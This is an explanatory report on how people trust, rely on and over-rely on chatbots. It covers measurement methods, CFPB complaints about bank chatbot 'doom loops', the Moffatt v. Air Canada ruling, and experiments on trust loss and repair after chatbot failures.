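# Frustration, Lost Trust and Over-Reliance: How Chatbots Harm Users in Health, Law and Finance

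## What do trust, reliance and over-reliance mean, and how are they measured?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to produce language. Some are company chatbots, which a firm deploys to serve its own customers, such as the assistant in a bank's app. Others are general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answer questions on any subject, including symptoms, tenancy disputes and pensions.

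Some of the harm that chatbots do depends on how the user and the system interact. This is called interaction-level harm, and it can't be found by reading the chatbot's output alone. Suppose a chatbot states the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller. One user checks the leaflet in the box and takes the right dose, while another trusts the chatbot's answer and is harmed. Even a correct answer doesn't help a user who stopped believing the chatbot after several bad answers, or who gave up after a conversational breakdown, when the chatbot fails to understand or answer and the task stalls.

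Tests of a model's accuracy don't measure what people do with its answers. The terms used to study that, including trust, reliance and over-reliance, are older than chatbots and come largely from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system whose answer may be wrong, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on that answer. Lee and See made this distinction in *Trust in automation* (2004) after finding that earlier writers had used "trust" for a belief, an attitude, an intention and an act. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They also adopted a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour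 such as reliance, as far as circumstances allow.

Anything that intervenes between those links can make reliance differ from trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Another customer may trust the adviser in general but turn down one particular recommendation.

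A user's trust in a system should match how reliable the system is, and the degree of this match is called trust calibration. High trust is therefore fine if the system deserves it. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust". They also describe specificity, which matters a great deal for general-purpose assistants. A user whose trust has high functional specificity trusts each function as much as that function deserves. A user with low specificity has one level of trust for the whole system, and may trust its tax calculations because it writes good letters.

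### Opposite ways to fail

In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, in which people stop monitoring the machine properly or its output biases their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. When the event to be detected is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones, and operators learn to ignore them all. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the people who have to work with the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

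Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and so reduced the benefit the controllers could have brought.

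Over-reliance on a chatbot means acting on its answer when the answer is wrong, or using it for tasks beyond its ability. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define it in nearly the same way and trace it to features of the model, the interface and the user. They distinguish it from overdependence, a lasting habit of using the chatbot in place of one's own judgment, which can develop without any act of over-reliance. Under-reliance means rejecting or avoiding a chatbot when its answer would have helped.

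Reducing over-reliance can easily increase under-reliance, and vice versa. A warning that makes users doubt every answer will lead some to reject bad advice and others to reject good advice. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To do this, users must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and trusting all answers more or less does not give them that ability.

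Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own knowledge or other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, takes its formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction from the machine, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a chatbot user makes an error of omission when the chatbot leaves out a dangerous drug interaction and the user, reassured, does not look for one.

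### Questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Such scales are easy to use and people answer them consistently, but they are a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and intended reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour.

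People's attitudes sometimes have no effect on what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that preference, but also that neither kind of advice changed what people did when their choices carried an incentive. Lee and See cite a 1993 result in which people who professed more trust in automation were better at monitoring it. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, against 18.7% for the others.

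*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person may rate a system highly only because it agrees with them.

### Counting what people do

The most direct behavioural measure of over-reliance is how often people end up with the system's answer when that answer is wrong. However, some of them may have held the same wrong view before they saw the advice. To check whether the advice changed a person's answer, researchers use a procedure called the judge-advisor system, in which participants answer alone, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure of this kind.

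When the answer is a number, the first and final estimates yield the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a repair will cost $200, a chatbot estimates $300, and the person settles on $240. The weight given to the advice is 40/100, or 0.4, because the person moved 40% of the way toward the chatbot's estimate. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the chatbot's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave one source of advice, an enterprise AI, an average weight of 0.38. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites 0.5 as a generally rational weight for advice that is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate.

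The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula's denominator is then zero. It can also miss influence that doesn't change the estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* found that advice close to a person's own estimate often left the estimate unchanged but raised the person's confidence in it. More fundamentally, the weight doesn't measure whether the advice was good. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from people across a range of estimation and forecasting tasks, a pattern they named algorithm appreciation. Whether that preference is a mistake depends on which adviser is more accurate.

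Schemmer and colleagues built correctness into the measure. They set aside the cases in which person and AI agree from the start, since nobody can tell there whose judgment the person relied on. The cases of disagreement then give two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right.
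- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person kept their own right answer / all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 100%. A user who always accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice would score 100% on both. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, while someone who rejects all advice scores the reverse. A RAIR below 100% indicates under-reliance and an RSR below 100% indicates over-reliance, so the two failures are measured separately.

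### A worked example

In an invented example, a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each before and after seeing a chatbot's answer. In 20 cases the person is wrong at first and the chatbot is right, and the person switches in 12 of them, a RAIR of 60%. In 10 cases the person is right at first and the chatbot is wrong, and the person keeps their answer in 7 of them, an RSR of 70%. In the other 70 cases the person and the chatbot agree from the start, with both right in 60 and both wrong in 10, and the person changes nothing. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two other common measures, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, which can both be calculated from the same 100 answers.

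| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers before and after advice | 70%, then 79% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the chatbot's | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the chatbot's answer, among initial disagreements | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Agreement with wrong advice | Final answers that match the chatbot's when it is wrong | 13 of 20 (65%) |
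| RAIR | Switches to a right answer, where the person was first wrong | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| RSR | Right answers kept, where the chatbot was wrong | 7 of 10 (70%) |

With the chatbot's advice, 12 wrong answers become right and 3 right answers become wrong, a net gain of 9. Reporting accuracy alone would show the gain but hide the 3 harmful reversals, in which the person would have been better off without the chatbot. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) also found changes in both directions in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 110 answers corrected and 23 overturned. The rate of agreement with wrong advice, which is 65% in the example, overstates how much the chatbot misled the user, because in 10 of the 13 cases of agreement the person had made the same mistake unaided.

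The size of the gain also depends on the mix of cases. If the numbers were reversed on a harder set of questions, with 10 chances to gain from the chatbot and 20 to lose by it, a person with the same habits would gain 6 correct answers and lose 6, for no net benefit.

Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter test, based on performance, which counts reliance as appropriate only if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The invented user narrowly fails this test because the chatbot alone would have scored 80%.

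Participants in their own experiment failed it too. The 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. People who saw only the verdict had a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%, which means they rejected most of the good advice but resisted bad advice fairly well. A second group also saw which words had driven the verdict. Their RAIR was higher, at about 39%, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Their RSR was about the same. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 in the first group and 4.40 in the second, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

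### What the measures miss in open conversation

These measures suit experiments in which the researchers choose the questions and know the answers. But asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice is itself a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they accept an answer. Few people do this unprompted when they open a chatbot, so over-reliance in ordinary use could well be worse than two-step experiments suggest. The choice of participants is also a problem. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks unrelated to anything they knew or cared about, and that 7 used a simulated AI. RAIR and RSR also don't measure severity, so a reversal about a hotel review counts the same as one about a drug dose.

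Reliance is hard to measure in open conversation, and better recruitment would not fix this. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such conversations often have no single moment of decision. The user asks, refines and asks again, and an early reply may shape how the user frames the problem long before there is an answer to accept or reject. Replies are also often partly right. A user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or the reverse, and a yes-or-no measure can't record either. On some subjects, there are no agreed correct answers to check replies against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, where over-reliance, in the sense of accepting a wrong answer, is hard even to define.

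Users also choose what to ask. A tenant might ask a chatbot for a polite letter agreeing to leave by the date on an eviction notice. The chatbot may write a faultless letter even though the notice is invalid, and the tenant may lose their home as a result. RAIR and RSR would not count this exchange, because the tenant accepted no false statement. Both ratios generally miss errors of omission because they start from an answer that somebody can mark wrong.

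Researchers have begun to try other measures, such as comparing texts. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) scored how closely participants' submitted plans resembled the AI's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. When participants had asked for advice, 53% of their answers scored above 0.8, compared with 5% when they had declined it. The score measures how much participants relied on the advice in free-text answers, but not whether that reliance was wise, since copying a good plan is sensible.

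Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging by outcomes instead, so that a person over-relies if they use the chatbot and do not achieve what they wanted. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it would class a patient who followed sound advice and stayed ill as over-reliant. They also suggest tracking whether users open the cited sources or ask follow-up questions. This avoids the problem because it measures how carefully people check, which is useful even when nobody knows whether the answer was right.

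## What frustrates people about chatbots, and what does it cost them?

Many complaints about company chatbots come from customers who never got an answer to their question, so they had nothing to rely on. The chatbot misunderstood the request or kept repeating an irrelevant reply, and the customer could not find a way to reach a person. Other customers got wrong answers.

US banking is a well-documented case. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, bank accounts and debt collection, published *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report that drew on complaints from the public. The agency estimated that more than 98 million people had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Each of the ten largest commercial banks had one.

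### Why customers get stuck

At the time, much of the industry used rule-based chatbots, which show a menu or search the customer's message for keywords and return a preset reply. A customer who wants to dispute a charge has to use wording the program recognises. Even then, the program may only be able to repeat the account record that the customer says is wrong. One customer told the CFPB that they found a company's FAQ page too general, so they tried its chatbot and got the same answers. Newer chatbots that run on LLMs can handle more varied wording, but they can also give false information that some users don't notice.

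The CFPB used the term "doom loop" for a conversation in which the chatbot keeps repeating unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a human. In one complaint, a person had received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The support system had apparently been designed only for customers. The phone line asked for account details the person didn't have, and the online chat kept asking the same questions and told them to log in, which they couldn't do without an account.

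Customers get stuck in a doom loop only when the chatbot can't solve their problem and there is no way out of the conversation. A more capable chatbot would prevent some loops, but a handoff to a human would end any of them. Some lawmakers have started to require handoffs. From January 1, 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

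Companies have a financial reason to make human staff hard to reach. The CFPB cited an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per customer interaction, though the figure comes from a 2017 forecast by Juniper Research. Competition does little to discourage this, because customers usually find out how good the support is only after they have signed up and something has gone wrong. Borrowers often can't choose the company that services their mortgage, and nobody chooses which credit reporting companies keep a file on them.

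### When lost time becomes lost money

Ten minutes stuck in a loop with a chatbot is an annoyance, but it becomes a material loss when the customer faces a deadline or money is already missing. One person who complained to the CFPB had a credit card payment due that day and could not get past the virtual assistant to make it. They expected a late fee and a late-payment mark on their credit record, after what they described as an excellent payment history. Another had spent two weeks trying to reach a person at a company that held their credit report. The company's automated system confirmed that the report was open to lenders, but the mortgage company still couldn't retrieve it, so the customer could not refinance their loan.

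Stalled disputes can be worse because the customer may not know that anything has stalled. One customer's bank said over chat that it would open a dispute and provide a temporary credit within 48 hours. The next week there was no credit and no dispute. A second chat agent confirmed that the first had never opened a dispute and promised to open one, but could not supply a case number. After another 48 hours, the customer was talking to a third agent. These agents may well have been people working from scripts, and the CFPB criticised both scripted staff and chatbots for failing to recognise disputes.

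Until the dispute is open, the customer goes without the money and may run up fees or interest on the disputed sum. They may also lose legal protection. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, for example, a credit card customer has to get written notice of a billing error to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. Someone who believes that a chat has opened the dispute could let that deadline pass, and without a case number they would struggle to show that they had complained. Similarly, the CFPB warned that a chatbot may not recognise when a customer is invoking a right under federal law.

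People with limited English are more likely to get stuck. Some chatbots respond only to certain phrases, which customers have to know, and the CFPB noted that developers train the technology on a limited number of dialects. It also reported higher rates of failed resolution among people with limited access to technology. *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* (Sweet, 2023), an Associated Press story on the CFPB's report, adds older customers to those who may end up in a loop. The evidence on age is thinner, since the report doesn't discuss older customers as a group, and neither source gives failure rates by age or language. Customers who find the phone easier than an app would clearly lose more when a company closes its phone line, but that describes only some older people.

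### The standing of the CFPB's report

The report never had legal force. The CFPB said in a note that the report imposed no obligations and did not interpret any law. Banks' duties come from consumer finance statutes, which apply whether a person or a chatbot deals with the customer.

Under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The chatbot report was not among them, but in the same notice the bureau said it was reducing its enforcement to what statute requires. A bank that ignores the report's warnings therefore faces less risk of enforcement by the bureau.

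The bureau has also stopped publishing the kind of evidence the report drew on. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it would no longer publish complaint narratives, which are customers' own accounts of what went wrong (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations*, 2026). It said the narratives are unverified, present one side and can mislead.

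That criticism is partly fair. The 2023 report quotes eight complaints and doesn't estimate how often chatbots fail. Its most striking figure, that 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated, comes from a survey quoted in a Forbes article, and the CFPB gave no sample size. The complaints are good evidence that these failures happen and of the harm they can do, but they tell us little about how common the failures are. Still, without new complaint narratives, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the move to LLMs has made doom loops rarer.

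### A wrong answer that seemed helpful

Unlike customers in a doom loop, Jake Moffatt had no sign that anything was wrong. The chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a clear and relevant but incorrect answer, which cost Moffatt several hundred dollars.

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt booked at full price, paying $794.98 (Canadian) to fly out and later $845.38 to return, and applied for the reduced rate within a week of the first booking.

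Air Canada refused. After months of emails, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

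The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or how they could know which part to believe.

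Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. As Business Law Today points out, this was not a court decision, so it is useful to other customers mainly for its reasoning. The award came 15 months after the first booking, and many people would give up sooner over a sum that small.

Moffatt over-relied on the chatbot in the research sense of the term, but the tribunal found the reliance reasonable. Over-reliance describes an outcome and doesn't imply that the user was careless. Moffatt had no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's, which came from the company that set the rules.

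### What customers say and what they do

Surveys are a better guide than complaints to how widespread dissatisfaction is, although companies with something to sell run many of them. Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to executives who buy customer-service technology, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

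That figure is a stated intention, which may not match what customers actually do. In the same survey, 49% of customers said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest contact with a company, but only 7% had used one. Gartner's analyst Eric Keller attributes the gap to past bad experiences. But the question was whether customers would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, so some of them may never have had the chance. Customers may also use chatbots more than they intend to. Someone who decides to stop using a bank's chatbot may use it again the next month because the bank offers nothing else.

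Customers are less hostile to AI in customer service than the 27% suggests. In Gartner's August 2026 release on the same survey, 50% said that generative AI makes their dealings with companies easier, while 87% said it was essential for companies using it to also offer access to a human. Many people must hold both views. Those unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a human if needed might change their minds. Customers who complained to the CFPB likewise objected less to starting with a machine than to having no way past it.

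The survey's figures on actual use come from customers' reports of their latest contact with a company. In that contact, they were about three times as likely to have used a third-party AI tool, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, as the company's own chatbot. According to Gartner's July 2026 release, use of third-party tools for this purpose had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022. In an earlier Gartner survey of 5,801 customers (2025), 51% of attempts to get customer service began on an outside platform such as Google, YouTube or ChatGPT. Search engines were the most common starting point, so the habit of looking elsewhere first extends well beyond AI.

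Greater use doesn't show that people get better answers. A general-purpose assistant can explain a refund policy or draft a complaint, but it can't open a dispute or cancel a fee without access to the company's systems. Keller notes that customers still go to the company for anything that involves their account. People who rely on a general-purpose assistant may also have less protection if its answer is wrong. Moffatt won because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's own website. A passenger who got the same wrong answer from ChatGPT would have a much weaker claim against the airline.

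### Time saved and access gained

Company chatbots answer immediately and at any hour, which helps customers who work during banking hours. Sweet writes that they may save people with routine questions minutes or hours on hold. According to the CFPB, nearly 32 million customers had used Bank of America's chatbot, Erica, in more than a billion interactions by October 2022. People probably wouldn't return to it that often for simple tasks if it usually failed them, though the count includes failed interactions. The CFPB accepted that chatbots can help with basic inquiries but said the problems arise with complex ones.

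Keller told the trade publication CX Dive that about half of customers have welcomed self-service for some time, so the even split over generative AI is not new. Removing a chatbot would make service worse for that half. These sources support the case that chatbots are convenient, but none of them compares how long the same problem takes with a chatbot and with a person, or counts the people who got help from a chatbot and would otherwise have had none.

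The benefit also depends on whether the problem suits a chatbot, and customers are not good at judging this. BizTechReports' *Only 8% of Customers Used a Chatbot During their Most Recent Customer Service Interaction* describes a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers were just 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return or cancellation than for a billing dispute, even though chatbots' success rates for the two differed significantly. If the chatbot fails, a customer making a return usually just has to try again, but one disputing a bill may have a deadline to meet.

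## What happens to trust and use when a chatbot fails again and again?

One failed task can sharply cut a customer's trust in a chatbot, but in experiments much of that trust returns once the chatbot completes another task. Researchers pay participants to continue after a failure, whereas customers outside the laboratory may never try again. In Gartner's survey, only 27% of people were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

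### One breakdown in three tasks

In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) asked 257 people in the UK to use a fictional bank's chatbot. Each person had three tasks, and the chatbot failed at the first, the second, the third or none of them. When it failed, it misread the request, asked the person to rephrase it and then gave up. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they could depend on the chatbot for that task, and at the end they rated it overall.

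Half of the participants had tasks of high criticality, such as reporting an unknown transaction or a card swallowed by a cash machine. The rest had routine tasks, such as asking about loan rates. Average overall trust was as follows:

| When the chatbot failed | High-criticality tasks | Low-criticality tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First task | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second task | 3.8 | 3.9 |
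| Third task | 3.3 | 3.7 |

A breakdown in the last task reduced overall trust about twice as much as one in the first. This may be because the last failure was still fresh when people filled in the questionnaire, or because an early failure was followed by two successes. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. If memory is the cause, the damage should fade by itself, but if later successes restore trust, the company needs the customer to come back.

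Trust in the chatbot for the failed task fell almost to the bottom of the scale, to between 1.0 and 1.2, but recovered just as abruptly. People whose first task failed rated their trust in the chatbot for the second at 6.1 (high criticality) or 5.8 (low criticality), about the same as participants who did the same tasks without an earlier failure. People also felt less happy and less in control after the breakdown, and most often described themselves as "frustrated" or "annoyed", but both ratings recovered after the next success.

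How critical the task was made no significant difference to overall trust or to the damage from a breakdown. Participants did recognise that some tasks were more serious, because they had said beforehand that they would be less likely to use a chatbot for them. But none of their own money was missing, and one participant felt "slightly frustrated but relieved it's only an experiment". This makes the null result weak evidence about a customer who finds a real transaction they don't recognise. The researchers also excluded 77 people who had not completed all the tasks. If some of them quit in annoyance, the results leave out those who reacted most strongly.

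*Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022) reports an earlier experiment, with 251 people and the same invented bank, that tested whether a human-like manner protects trust. About half of the participants talked to "Robin", who had a human face and a chatty style, and the others to an "automated customer service agent". Any breakdown came in the second of three tasks. For some participants, the chatbot understood the request after they rephrased it, while for others it never did.

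| Overall trust (1 to 7) | Human-like | Not human-like |
|---|---|---|
| No breakdown | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Breakdown, then success | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Breakdown, no success | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Trust was only slightly lower when people had to rephrase than when there was no breakdown, and the difference was not statistically significant. Trust fell sharply only when people never got an answer. Robin's manner raised overall trust slightly but did not reduce the loss of trust after a breakdown.

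### Does distrust spread?

Participants in both experiments largely confined their distrust to the task that had failed. In the 2022 experiment, those who never got an answer to the second task still rated the chatbot 5.2 (human-like) or 5.1 on the third, not significantly lower than the other groups' ratings. Participants gave all their ratings at the end of the session, which may have encouraged them to contrast the tasks, but Følstad and colleagues asked for ratings after each task and found the same recovery. This pattern is close to what Lee and See call functional specificity. However, overall trust did fall, so the distrust was not entirely confined to the failed task.

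Errors that look like good answers may do longer-lasting damage. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), an AI answered trivia and maths questions and showed how confident it was. Five confidently wrong answers were enough to affect users' trust in the long term. When the researchers put such errors into only one type of question, users at least partly distinguished between the two types in how much they trusted the AI.

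It is less clear whether one bad chatbot harms trust in the next. In a companion analysis of the same 251 people, *Effects of Prior Experience, Gender, and Age on Trust*, Law, van As and Følstad grouped participants by their satisfaction with customer-service chatbots they had used before. The least satisfied group rated their overall trust in the new chatbot 3.3 on average, compared with 4.3 for the middle group and 5.4 for the most satisfied. Distrust may have carried over from one company's chatbot to another's, but participants answered the questions about earlier chatbots after the session, so those annoyed by the new one may have remembered the old ones less fondly.

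Neither age nor gender had a significant effect on overall trust. But only 10 of the 251 participants were over 60, and all of them came from an online platform for paid research, so the result provides little evidence about older customers who find chatbots hard to use.

### Three mistakes by a robot

Participants in the bank experiments each faced at most one unrepaired breakdown. The best-known evidence on repeated mistakes comes from a study by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes the task, set in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked boxes, and the person checked each serial number against a display before the box went onto a conveyor belt. Sometimes the robot brought the wrong box, which lost the team time and possibly points, and then tried to repair the person's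 trust.

The robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained the mistake or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these strategies had fully restored people's view of its ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, while denials consistently worked worst. This may be because the participants could see the wrong serial number for themselves.

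The study's design doesn't establish a three-mistake limit, although Robert said in *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan press release, that the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out". The researchers measured trustworthiness only once, so they couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked after the first or second mistake and then stopped working. Esterwood also describes another of his studies, which measured trust after each mistake and found that repairs had a significant effect only after the second. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a study of robots that help people with physical care, trust in a bathing robot fell when errors began but then returned almost to its starting level, even though the errors continued. The researchers suggest that people may not have found these mistakes very serious.

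In the warehouse study, as in a customer-service breakdown, people saw each failure as it happened. The study is therefore a poor guide to fluent false answers, which users may never notice. Its participants also had no other robot to turn to, while a chatbot user can often phone the company or open ChatGPT. The finding that words don't fully make up for repeated visible mistakes probably applies to chatbots too, but there is no good reason to expect the limit to be three mistakes.

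Some direct evidence on chatbots comes from three experiments in Omodara's (2025) thesis, *Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search*. They used a prototype financial chatbot that gave wrong facts, misread questions or replied late. Omodara reports that users tolerate errors only up to certain thresholds, and that empathy and personalised replies soften the effect of minor failures.

### Algorithm aversion and its limits

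A user who abandons a chatbot after it makes a mistake may be wrong to do so. People who have seen an algorithm err tend to prefer a human forecaster, even one who is less accurate, and so rely on the algorithm too little (under-reliance). Dietvorst and colleagues named this pattern algorithm aversion in 2015.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar harm in prediction tasks. The AI was more accurate than people on average, but after participants followed it on a task where their own estimate was better, they gave it less weight on the next task, and their next prediction tended to be less accurate. This drop in accuracy was clear among participants who learned the right answers and borderline among those who did not.

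Later work with LLMs suggests that aversion depends heavily on such feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was an LLM, which the researchers told to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

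With that feedback, participants followed the helpful LLM 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without it, the LLM's record made no reliable difference, and an LLM that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. Students in a pretest got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so most participants had little basis for noticing the errors themselves.

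Reliance on the LLMs tended to be high from the start. A good record did little to raise it, and it fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, participants trusted LLM advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record helped the LLMs more than it helped the humans. These results count against the idea that people generally dislike advice from machines, as does the algorithm appreciation that Logg, Minson and Moore found. They are consistent with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, who studied what people do after they see an algorithm fail.

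### When trust falls but the money stays in

The bank experiments measured trust but not whether participants would go on using the chatbot after it failed. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) also measured behaviour. In each of seven rounds, 132 students in Shanghai received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to let a chatbot called Tobi invest in digital art. A research assistant played Tobi from a script, and the researchers arranged losses in rounds four and six. After each result, the students rated their trust in Tobi from 0 to 10.

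After the first loss, average trust fell by a quarter, from 8.2 to 6.2, but the next stake fell by only 7%, from 76 coins to 71. After the second loss, trust fell to its lowest point, 5.5, but the students then made their largest investment of the game, 79 coins. The paper suggests that they invested so much because it was the last round. The rules may have encouraged this, since the top five players had a chance of a bonus and the coins were not the students' own money. Even so, lower stated trust didn't guarantee lower reliance.

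Tobi's manner also affected how much the students invested. It addressed about half of them as "friend" and spoke to them as equals, and it addressed the others as "master" and behaved like a servant. In the first round, before Tobi had a track record, the friend group invested 76 coins on average and the servant group 66. After the first loss, rated trust fell by 1.5 points in the friend group and 2.6 in the servant group. The paper concludes that friendliness softened the damage and helped trust recover, citing relatively stable investment as evidence. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much investment fell or recovered, or in how much rated trust recovered.

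Steadier trust would probably not be a benefit here. Tobi's friendliness was unrelated to the quality of its advice, yet it led students to put about 16% more at risk in the first round. If a friendly tone also makes customers take losses less seriously, they can lose more money to a poor adviser before they leave.

However, one loss is weak evidence against an adviser in a risky market. Tobi's investments succeeded in five of seven rounds, and a student who gave up after round four would have missed two gains. Steady trust is reasonable when the adviser's overall record is good. A bank that judges its chatbot by how little trust falls after an error will not learn whether customers are right to keep trusting it.

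### An illustration of how trust might change

In the early rounds of the investment game, each success raised average trust by about 0.4 points, while the first loss cut it by 2.1. This fits a review that Følstad and colleagues cite, which found that trust falls more steeply when a system becomes less reliable than it rises after a similar improvement.

A simple rule with invented numbers can illustrate what follows from this. Trust, T, is the user's estimate of how often the chatbot is right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

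- After a success: new T = T + 0.1 × (1 − T)
- After a failure: new T = T − 0.3 × T

If a user's trust starts at 0.70, one failure lowers it to 0.49, and it takes about five successes to recover. Three failures in a row lower it to 0.24, and recovery then takes nine successes. The rule also reproduces the direction of the order effect in the bank experiment. With one failure in three tasks, trust ends at 0.59 if the failure comes first, 0.56 if second and 0.53 if last.

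Over many uses, trust settles around a level that depends on p, the share of answers that seem right to the user:

long-run T = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.3(1 − p))

If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and the user notices every error, this gives a trust level of 0.75. The user trusts the chatbot less than its accuracy warrants, as in algorithm aversion. If the chatbot is right only 75% of the time, trust settles at 0.50.

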